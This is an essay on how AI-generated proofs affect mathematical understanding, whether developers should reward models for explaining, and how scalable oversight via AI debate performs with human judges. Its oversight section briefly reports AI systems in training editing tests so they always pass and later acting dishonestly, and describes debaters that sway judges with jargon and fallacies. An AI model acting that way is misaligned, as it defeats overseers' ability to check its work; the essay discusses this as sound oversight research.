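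Mathematicians' own accounts suggest that their field rewards proving theorems more than helping people understand. Thurston complained in 1994 that the emphasis on "theorem-credits" held mathematics back. The mathematician David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that solving a well-known conjecture permanently raised his standing, although he thinks the definitions he had devised beforehand were much better mathematics. Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, quotes him as saying that he probably wouldn't have had the chance without a Fields Medal.

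The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't refute the medallists. Rewarding theorems was reasonable as long as people had to gain some insight to earn the reward. Doğan's point does show that theorems were already a poor proxy for understanding before AI, since rewarding them gave little credit to people who explained things. It also shows that developers could achieve only so much by changing how they train models. Even if a model explained its proofs very well, young mathematicians would have little reason to study them if departments only hired people for new theorems.

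Several mathematicians have therefore proposed changing the rewards. Gowers imagines that one person gets an AI system to solve an important problem, and another works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. He would give most of the credit to the second. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, wants academic credit for "motivated explanations", which introduce a new concept only after the reader has seen the problem it addresses. One can assess such an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. Sanderson admits that this test is less exact than checking a proof, and that there will never be a version of Lean for it.

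This view does not require leaving problems unsolved so that people can experience solving them. András Juhász of the University of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he would not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He would judge discoveries by whether they add to public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever made them.

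### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

A working group of 16 researchers, most of them mathematicians, organised before the medallists did. They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, after a conference in the Netherlands the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The group values proofs because they give the highest degree of certainty and also help people understand why their conclusions are true. They add that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument, however long it is. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), a member of the group, goes further and calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

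In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede set a similar pair of requirements, arguing that a solution to a mathematical problem needs a proof in two senses. A formal proof is a proof in the logical sense. In the intelligible sense, a proof consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, communicate and use to make further progress. They wrote a few days after OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and they argued that the company had supplied an answer rather than a solution. They compared OpenAI with the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything, though they accepted that OpenAI had supplied much more than the computer did and that its formal proof was an important contribution.

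In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they applied the argument to Alpöge's result. They say proofs have to be shareable as well as intelligible, so that one expert can pass the ideas on to another. Part of their reason is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without relying on testimony, because in principle anyone can check it themselves.

That reason is weaker in this case than it looks. Sutherland ran the checkers on Alpöge's code himself, so he didn't have to take anyone's word that they accepted it. He did have to rely on the programs and the machines, but people who check a long proof by hand rely on their own memory and attention, which also fail. However, he couldn't get any of the ideas from the checkers. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument when they say that mathematicians need those ideas to go further.

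A critic may reply that redefining "proof" settles nothing about value. If everyone called Alpöge's code a certificate instead of a proof, a programmer who uses Miller's primality test would have the same grounds for trusting the test, and number theorists would understand no more than they did before.

This seems right, and the disagreement can be stated without arguing over definitions. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call a proof correct if someone could formalise it, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in gaining mathematical knowledge. They argue that a proof can have either property without the other. On these terms, Alpöge's code is correct, and the open question is how many of a proof's other roles it can fill. De Toffoli and Duede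 answer that mathematicians can't yet learn from it, teach it or build on its ideas, which doesn't depend on how they define a proof. They also note that the Clay Mathematics Institute gave understanding, along with certainty, as a reason for wanting a proof in the Navier–Stokes case.

### Counting what people have yet to understand

The same distinction applies outside mathematics. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question, about a vaccine, a protein or an open conjecture, but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers, but in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could say why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Heidari is a computer scientist and Mohseni a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume throughout that AI is better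 than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still apply as the systems improve.

They argue that one indispensable aim of science is an understanding of the world that people share and pass on to the next generation. What they call a verified finding is much the same as a verified answer. They call it an understood finding once members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it, and until then they count it as only *potential* progress.

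Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

- A paper that reports a finding by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Anyone whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands should say so.
- Funders should pay for the work of coming to understand such findings, and institutions should give credit for it.
- Researchers should start with the findings whose failure would cost most, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people choose to pursue.

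The Riemann hypothesis would be near the top of the list, because so much other work assumes it.

The rules don't require anyone to hold back a useful answer. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would let them use a treatment found by an AI system on the same terms, once it had passed its trials. In exceptional emergencies, they would also let researchers temporarily skip the work of understanding, if the people affected or their representatives had agreed democratically. They concede that trying to understand results that already work leaves less effort for finding new ones.

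They suggest that the size of the gap could indicate how dependent a field is on AI, but that number would be tricky to use. Suppose a field verifies 100 findings a year and comes to understand 80 of them. AI then raises the number verified to 1,000 and, because it explains some results well, the number understood to 160. The share that people understand has fallen from 80 per cent to 16 per cent, yet they understand twice as many findings as before. A field that cared only about the share could raise it by asking fewer questions. Labelling each result as understood or not also hides how many people understand it and how well. Tao's ranking of the three proofs of 20 November by how digested they were keeps some of that information.

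### Which reasons bear on training

Heidari and Mohseni think that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets a community notice and correct failures, and that a society needs it to decide for itself what to pursue. The Leiden group adds that experts need it to come up with significant new questions. Not all of these reasons imply that developers should train AI in a particular way.

If understanding is valuable in itself, that is because a person has achieved it, and a developer can't do that for them. Gowers came to understand difference sequences by working them out, and he might have gained less if a model had explained them straight away. People can protect this value by deciding when to use AI, just as someone doing a crossword can choose not to look at the solutions. The value of understanding gives developers some reason to make a model that can offer a hint or a readable argument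 to people who want one, but it is no objection to giving an opaque answer to someone who only needs the answer. Nor does it show that everyone else should wait for results so that mathematicians can enjoy finding them, which Gowers considers a poor argument even though he has enjoyed finding them for forty years.

The strongest argument for changing the training is the need for new questions. A model may find a new idea that at first exists only in what the model has written. If the idea is buried in a proof of 17 million lines, users can't recover it just by working more carefully or using AI less. Rewarding the model only for proofs the kernel accepts doesn't train it to make the idea clear. The argument is much weaker if other people or AI systems can easily extract the idea afterwards, or if AI systems become good at asking the next questions themselves. In the second situation, people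 might still want to choose which questions matter, which would require them to understand at least what the results mean.

Whether a community stays able to judge results depends on both how AI systems are trained and what people do. Heidari and Mohseni divide this ability into comprehending a claim, assessing it critically, and retaining the skills to do the work without depending on a particular AI system. Training AI systems to produce arguments that people can question could help with comprehension. Skills depend on practice, so Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to work without AI until they are competent, and universities to test them in person. The loss of culture that Gowers fears is mainly a problem of motivation, and well-explained proofs won't keep a subject alive if nobody wants to read them. Oversight requires more of training, because people then have to judge the AI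 system as well as its results.

In the main statements of this view, nobody asks developers to reward models for explaining. The medallists say that AI companies must address the problem urgently, but they don't say how. The Leiden group discusses how developers use formal proofs in training, but its request about training is that nobody use authors' work as data without their consent. Heidari and Mohseni write for scientists, and the standard they offer companies concerns the release of results. Companies should release them openly, with machine-checkable proofs and money for people to study them, and no faster than the community can examine them. Anyone who wants to argue from these positions for a new training target has to show that people would understand more if the original system had learned to explain than if someone else explained its proofs later, and that the extra understanding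 is worth the answers they would have to give up.

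## The view that a verified answer is enough and explanation can come later

Developers who reward a system only for verified answers can argue that people don't need to understand most of the answers, as long as the answers are right. They can also argue, more moderately, that people should understand the answers but that another system or a person can explain them afterwards. The people who hold these views mostly write about what mathematics is for rather than about training. But if either view is right, developers don't need to change what they reward an answer-finding system for.

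### Understanding as a luxury

In Proofs and Prompts, the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen called understanding a luxury because the natural world is full of things that nobody fully understands. He agrees with the Fields medallists that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he predicts that their objections "will not age well".

Nguyen argues that experts already rely on theorems they haven't worked through. A number theorist who needs a result from geometry looks it up, checks that its conditions hold and uses it. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. Nguyen thinks expertise has always been selective, so a machine's formally verified proof simply adds to the tools available.

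He is right about the person who uses the theorem, but when people prove a theorem, someone can also answer questions about it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the usual standard. Mathematicians should understand the arguments in their papers, have verified them themselves and take responsibility for them, and those who make a significant advance give talks and answer colleagues' questions. Nobody can yet do this for Alpöge's proof. A number theorist can safely cite his theorem, but has nobody to ask whether the method would still work if the conditions changed slightly.

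Nguyen also argues that what counts as understanding changes with the tools. Mathematicians began with geometric constructions and went on to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. Finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, but now people with no expertise can do it with a satellite receiver, and nobody regrets the change. Alonso (2026) reports another example from the mathematician Dutykh in *Reseña de «Applied mathematics has met the machine before»*, a short review on a computational logic blog. When computers arrived, the people who had done calculations by hand became programmers, and applied mathematics moved from doing arithmetic to designing algorithms.

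In both examples, people exchanged one kind of understanding for another. The programmers stopped doing long division but understood the algorithms that did it for them. The engineers behind satellite navigation know why a receiver gives the right position, even if drivers don't. A closer parallel to an unread proof would be a navigation system that worked without any engineer knowing why. People would probably use it, and might be right to, but they would struggle to design a better one.

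Nguyen also argues that a truth can be useful even if no one understands it. He directs this argument especially at Platonists, who believe that mathematical facts hold independently of what people know. For them, a machine that establishes more facts serves part of the purpose of mathematics. Others go further. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophical critique, researchers who build theorem-proving systems often justify their goals by treating correctness as the ultimate aim, which would make such systems the ideal source of proofs.

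Mathematicians disagree about how much value there is in knowing that a statement is true without understanding why. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, recalls that a year before Alpöge's result Jordan Ellenberg had imagined a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said, "I just don't care that that exists." Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité takes a more moderate view in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He writes that knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous", even if he finds the proof unilluminating. If an AI system settled a question about configuration spaces that has bothered him for years, he would be very interested, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true.

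*On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, an essay on a Weizmann Institute website, helps explain the disagreement by setting apart claims that people use only as tools, with no interest in their content. A verified answer seems to be enough for these claims. But nobody can sort theorems this way permanently, because someone else may be mainly interested in a theorem that others use only as a tool.

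Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, sounds even happier than Nguyen with answers alone. When Bischoff asked him in *Can AI make mathematics more human?* whether the prospect of a mathematical breakthrough by AI worried him, he replied, "Not at all." He said he didn't need to prove the theorems himself: "I just want to know the answers."

In the same interview, though, he said that people would remain indispensable for interpreting results and deciding which are interesting and why. They probably couldn't do that for results they didn't understand at all. He compared mathematics to the music of Bach, which moves him although he didn't compose it. The comparison fits a proof that people can follow, but nobody can yet appreciate Alpöge's 17 million lines that way. He was less cheerful at a panel discussion reported by Physics World, where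 he remarked that generative AI does mathematics so well "without any understanding of mathematics" and asked, "Where is our place?"

### Finding and explaining as separate jobs

The more moderate defence fits how mathematicians describe their own work. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* reports that Terence Tao, at a Stanford symposium in May 2026, divided the writing of a proof into generation, verification and digestion. The first two stages settle whether a statement is true, and AI has made both much faster. Tao called digestion "subjective and human-paced".

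Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reaches a longer list of steps by starting with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and asking what would go wrong. Many of the solutions would be false, so mathematicians also have to verify them. They might then have many correct proofs that nobody understood, so they need clear write-ups. Even a clear proof contributes little until other mathematicians have absorbed it into their own work. The last and slowest step is to put the result into the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

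That last step supports the idea that explanation can come later. Even people's first proofs have often been rough, and others have found better ones over the following years, so it would be odd to demand the textbook version from an AI system straight away. Tao also thinks that authors and their tools can't optimise the community's acceptance of a result by themselves, so no change to a model's training would be enough to secure it.

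Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has formally verified it. He thinks authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By this standard, a human author has to understand the first proof, even if someone else later finds the right one.

Separating an answer from its explanation can also lose information. Tao notes that authors help their readers by describing their insights and false starts, whereas AI systems' output includes little about how they solved a problem, especially when their developers keep the workings secret. Someone who explains a proof a year later may have only the finished argument. They can see that each step follows but not which alternatives failed, so they may not understand why the proof takes the route it does. Developers could reduce this loss without a new training target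 by saving a model's working notes and releasing them with the proof. That would help only if people could understand the notes, and rewarding only verified answers doesn't train a model to make them understandable.

### A second system to do the explaining

In *Proofs and Prompts*, M. Levent Doğan, the Munich postdoctoral researcher who criticised mathematicians for rewarding output, raises another objection to the medallists' declaration. He asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at the rest of mathematics, including explanation. According to Alonso (2026) in *Reseña de «Is mathematics over, or just graduating?»*, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy calls a similar assumption the fallacy of "static thinking". Szegedy argues that people who say AI will never build theories or pose conjectures overlook how fast it is changing.

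Some evidence supports Doğan's view. Tao describes a test by the First Proof project in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems for correctness and writing quality. The project used models publicly available in late May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, the experts judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. This shows that specialists could follow the solutions, but not how much anyone learned from them.

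If AI can explain results, a developer could leave the answer-finding system unchanged and use a second system to explain what it finds. The second system could write differently for students and specialists, and explain only the results that people want to understand. A better explainer built next year could also explain this year's proofs, whereas an explanation written along with a proof is limited by the ability of the model that wrote it.

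But someone still has to train the second system to explain the answers, and a kernel can't grade explanations. People who propose a second system therefore agree that developers should train one system to help people understand. They deny only that the system that finds the answers needs the same training.

Rewarding models for pleasant writing would not be enough. Idrissi finds that current models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and bury the key point in a passing phrase. Tao has noticed the same fault, but he also worries that a model might polish away the signs of difficulty in a proof, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these help readers see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991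 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) may contain the best reply to Doğan's question. Litt imagines a machine that understands its results, writes beautiful expositions of them and has a good sense of what interests people. He argues that even this machine would not in itself produce human understanding, because people would still have to learn what it had written. He therefore expects more need for human mathematicians, as long as people value understanding. His argument applies equally to an answer-finding system trained to explain.

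### Paying people to explain

Grant Sanderson proposes another way to get the explaining done, which is to give academic credit for motivated explanations. He means any work that mainly tries to answer the question "how would you think of that?" Such work isn't popularisation, and its readers may need to be experts. Sanderson offers it as a new proxy for understanding, now that proofs no longer serve as one.

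Every statement in a proof must be correct, but the writer of a motivated explanation may begin with an idea that isn't quite right, as long as readers can see why someone would have had it. The writer should also explain why the theorem was worth posing and what people use it for.

A motivated explanation of the calculator numbers could start with a wrong guess. All 16 numbers read the same in both directions, and 11 divides every six-digit palindrome, so a reader might guess that 37 does too. But dividing 122221 by 37 leaves a remainder of 10. The reader can then ask what the calculator numbers have that 122221 lacks, notice that their digits are evenly spaced, and see the point of writing those digits as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The algebra is the same as in the explanatory proof, but the reader now knows why someone would try it.

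Alonso (2026) writes in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»* that Sanderson also imagines people taking open problems of exposition as seriously as unproved conjectures, and departments valuing good textbooks when they hire.

A few days before Sanderson's proposal, Litt had warned against rewarding skills such as exposition because AI is currently worse at them. Models improve much faster than universities change, so a department could finish rewriting its hiring rules just as AI caught up. This is a problem for Sanderson's proposal to use explanations as a new proxy for understanding. If a model can write a good motivated explanation, putting your name on one no longer shows that you understand anything, just as putting your name on a proof no longer does. Departments would have to assess the person, perhaps by asking them to give the sort of talk Tao describes and take questions.

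Without some such reward, people may never do the explaining. Idrissi writes that finding the useful results, connecting them and explaining them "will not happen simply because the results exist". People need time and recognition to do this work, and mathematicians have a poor record of giving either. Bessis jokes that in the theorem economy expository work "counts negative", and quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". At the Stanford symposium, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested giving more prestige to books that draw out insights common to many solutions. Panidapu, a student there, points out that the profession has no incentives to support this.

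Tao wrote in August that websites such as the database of Paul Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for a substantial number of them no expert had yet volunteered even to check the argument and vouch for it. The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that people soon started trying to explain Alpöge's proof, though they may not succeed, but a verified answer to an obscure question may never be read.

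This is a good reason to train the answer-finding system itself to explain. If it wrote a usable explanation with every answer, some explanation would exist even when nobody had a career reason to write one. Someone who prefers to explain later can reply that not everything is worth explaining, and that a second system could write an explanation whenever somebody asked for one. Nguyen's response in Proofs and Prompts welcomes how machine proofs force mathematicians to consider what is worth understanding. Explaining on request works when people know which results to ask about, but it works less well when an opaque proof of a dull theorem contains a new idea, because nothing prompts anyone to look.

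Some groups have started to propose rewards for explanation. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that academic incentives change as the relative merits of different types of work change, and that publications make room for exposition. It urges departments to adopt what they can of its advice on hiring and review now, though it says the changes may temporarily mean more work for staff. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence asks AI companies to fund the study of their systems' findings through grants or conferences run by non-profit institutions. Departments and companies can ignore these recommendations.

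### What waiting would cost

Waiting for an explanation can do harm. Suppose an AI system designs a treatment for a disease that kills 2,000 people a year. The treatment passes its clinical trials, which suggest that it would prevent 60 per cent of those deaths, but nobody knows why it works. Researchers think they could find out in a year. Holding the treatment back until then would lead to 1,200 preventable deaths.

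Understanding the treatment might reveal a danger that the trials had missed. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a danger that would kill 1,000 people before doctors noticed it, and that a year's study would certainly reveal it. On average, waiting for the study would save 50 lives but lose 1,200. At the same odds, waiting would be worthwhile only if the danger would kill more than 24,000 people.

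András Juhász of Oxford uses a similar comparison in Proofs and Prompts against people who would keep AI away from certain mathematical problems. He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that what matters is running the experiments themselves and the deep understanding they gain. He argues that if solving the protected problems has no public value, it is unclear why society should pay people to study them, and if it does have value, the ban holds back something people could use.

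Delay also harms mathematical research. By late September, OpenAI had announced many new results without giving details. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve?»* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal proof, calls this secrecy a form of censorship that makes researchers waste time on problems already solved. Researchers would waste time in the same way if companies kept every proof private until somebody could explain it. Tao's rule about publication would have this effect if it applied to posting code online as well as to journals. People could start studying Alpöge's proof because he released it before he understood it.

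These are strong arguments against withholding answers, but they have little bearing on how AI systems should be trained. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors can give patients a tested treatment while researchers investigate how it works. Juhász also defends more than a bare verified answer, since he argues that when a model produces a "checkable, human-readable proof", others can study and generalise its techniques. A model trained to write readable proofs would suit his argument better than one that produced 17 million lines without a comment.

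The drawback of requiring explanations that matters for training is the number of answers developers would give up. To extend the invented example, suppose a system rewarded only for verified answers finds 20 treatments a year, but would find 18 if it also had to learn to explain them. Researchers who understand a treatment can sometimes adapt it to another disease. If they could do this for one in four of the 18, they would have 22.5 treatments a year on average, compared with 20 without explanations.

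A second system changes the comparison because it could explain all 20 treatments. If its explanations were as good as those from the system that had learned to explain, researchers would end up with 25 treatments, minus any they gave up to run the second system. But if it had only the finished designs to work from, and its explanations let researchers adapt just one treatment in 20, they would have 21, and the system that had learned to explain would do better. All these figures are made up. The choice depends on how many answers are lost by training a system to explain, and on how much worse a later explanation is than one from the system that found the answer.

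### What users ask for

Many people who put a question to an AI system want only the answer, and a system that insisted on teaching them would be paternalistic. Gowers didn't want to tell mathematicians who care most about solutions that their temperament was wrong, and it would be even stranger to tell an engineer or a nurse that. Idrissi values explanation above solving well-known problems, but he calls this a matter of taste. He accepts that an applied mathematician may put applications first and that society's priorities may differ from his.

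If a developer rewarded a model according to how well users later solved similar problems without it, the model might score best by withholding answers and making people work them out, as a good tutor sometimes does. That would help a student who had asked for a tutor, but it would frustrate a nurse who needed to check a dose quickly, and could endanger the patient.

However, developers could train a model to give the answer first and explain only on request, or to ask users what they want. The argument from choice counts against making explanations compulsory, but it also supports making good ones available, because people who want to understand an answer have no choice if the model can only produce answers that nobody can follow.

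Choices that are reasonable for each person can still harm a field. One number theorist can use a theorem without learning its proof and do no harm, but if all of them do this, nobody can teach the proof to the next generation, which is the collective loss that Gowers fears. Under the more moderate defence, universities can prevent this by paying some people to understand the result, leaving everyone else free to use it. This requires far fewer people to change what they do than a rule that every user must learn the proof, but it depends on universities paying for the work.

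The argument also applies only to people who decide for themselves whether to rely on an answer they don't understand. A programmer who uses Miller's primality test without understanding why it works has made that choice, but when a hospital or a government acts on an answer that nobody understands, the people it affects usually haven't.

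## The view that people must understand AI's work in order to oversee it

Nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to know it is correct, because the kernel has checked it. Most of the work people give AI systems has no such check. If a system designs flood defences for a town, someone has to be able to reject a bad design, and they may not notice it is bad unless they understand it. On this view, people need to understand AI's work for their own safety, whether or not they value understanding for its own sake.

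The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should be able to reject AI work that is harmful or that isn't what they asked for.
2. Most of this work has no formal test that could reject it for them.
3. Without a formal test, people can judge a piece of work only if they grasp it to some extent.
4. So once AI systems produce work that people can't grasp, people can no longer oversee them.

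Scalable oversight researchers look for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. They worry most about training. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argues that alignment has to happen during training because a system's behaviour is difficult to repair afterwards. If an overseer mistakes bad work for good during training, they reward it, and the system learns to produce more of it.

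### Testing the argument

Most people would agree that someone should be able to reject a harmful design, but it is less obvious that this has to be a person, since an AI system might become a better judge of flood defences than any engineer. *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* argues that people are by definition the more accurate judges of human values, and that developers will have to keep asking them because their values keep changing. For example, a town may prefer a lower wall that lets in a flood once a century to a higher one that hides the river. To make that choice, the residents have to understand what each wall would do, but not how the system calculated its height.

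There is a shortage of formal tests for AI's work. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in social science. Whoever set the task won't have listed every requirement, for example that the agent mustn't calculate hundreds of statistics and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Tests can be unreliable even for software, which people can check by running it. AI systems in training often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass, and some that learned to do this later behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to coding. Formal proof can give stronger guarantees than tests, but only for properties that someone has written down.

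The third premise is the vaguest, because "to some extent" could mean almost anything. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) supports it with the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or an experiment. People who don't understand the science will struggle to give the system useful feedback. But people also judge many things by results. Irving et al. point out that an amateur at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and see who wins. Judging by results works when they come quickly and failure does little harm, but a town needs to know whether its flood wall will hold before a flood comes.

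People may also fail to understand an AI's work because they lack the time to examine it. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes AI systems that take so many actions that nobody has time to look into each one, although a person could eventually understand any of them. Its author thinks this situation is more central than the usual picture, in which a powerful AI takes actions with subtle properties that people can't understand. In the discussion of the post, the author adds that an overseer doesn't have to know the best answer to a problem, only how good the proposed answer is.

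The conclusion therefore follows only if people must understand most of a piece of work to judge it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge work while understanding much less of it.

### How debate works

In its simplest form, debate is a game between two AI systems, often two copies of the same one:

1. Both systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each can point out flaws in what the other has said.
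3. When the turns run out, a person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes winning moves more likely.

After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth.

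Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with the question of how many primes there are up to 100. The right answer is 25, but one system, Alice, says 26. Alice must then split the range in two and give a count for each half. The other system, Bob, disputes the count for one half, and Alice has to split that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
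| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 | 51–75 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 4 in 51–62, 3 in 63–75 | 51–62 |
| 51–62 | 4 | 2 in 51–56, 2 in 57–62 | 51–56 |
| 51–56 | 2 | 2 in 51–53, 0 in 54–56 | 51–53 |
| 51–53 | 2 | 1 in 51, 1 in 52–53 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge works out that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. If she had said 25 and split the ranges honestly, both halves would have been right every time, and Bob would have had no error to expose.

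The judge has checked six additions and one multiplication. They know that 26 is wrong, but they haven't counted the primes and don't know where most of them are. For a range up to a billion, Alice would need about 30 splits instead of six, and the judge would still have only one number to test. The judge does need to understand one thing about the whole problem, which is that the primes in a range are those in its first half plus those in its second. Otherwise they wouldn't see how the status of 51 shows that 26 is wrong.

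The same can happen with work that has no neat mathematical structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems arguing about a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the calculation step by step, and Bob replies that a library it uses doesn't behave as she assumes. She cites the library's documentation. He answers that the documentation covers a different version from the one the company runs. The judge looks up the version and decides without reading the rest of the change.

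In theory, a judge can decide a debate by inspecting very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge has to inspect only 23 binary digits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its two inputs and its output. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob never fails to find the error.

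If debate works like this, people can oversee an AI system whose work they mostly don't understand, though they still need to understand the last disputed claim and why it bears on the question. The fourth line of the argument would then be false as stated.

### Experiments with human judges

Early trials with people were discouraging. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about short stories, and to rebut each other. Judges had five minutes for each decision and could consult the story. Under the first set of incentives, judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who saw only the story and some quoted extracts. The difference could have been chance.

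The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more reason to rely on the debaters because they could not see the story themselves. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took part as debaters and judges. The debaters could reveal short, verified quotations, and the judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Other judges heard from only one expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing the single expert. The debaters had revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story, so judges usually reached the right verdict about a story they could not have summarised.

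When GPT-4 did the arguing in the same study, debate had no advantage over a single expert, partly because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer version and had it choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges who had not read the story were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

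The judges in these story experiments had no opinion beforehand, but overseers often do, so two later studies used judges with strong or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in all. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

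| Study | What judges had to decide | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Questions about a story they hadn't read | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about a story they hadn't read | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether claims about COVID-19 were true | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two claims about a technology was true | 49% | 58% |

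The gap is close to ten points each time, which is encouraging given how different the subjects are. The 2026 study had only about 100 people in each experiment, so a gap of that size between groups could be due to chance, but the judges in the debate group improved significantly from their starting point of 41 per cent. Still, 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

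The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real systems are usually right, so a harder test is whether an overseer does better than someone who accepts every answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Simple aids, such as reading arguments for both answers, gave no overall advantage, though the arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people searched the web to check the system's answers and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

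Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression. Among 369 people, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects a debater trying to exploit the judge rather than an average one. But training might produce such a debater. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate rewards a model for persuading the judge, even though the most persuasive answer may not always be true.

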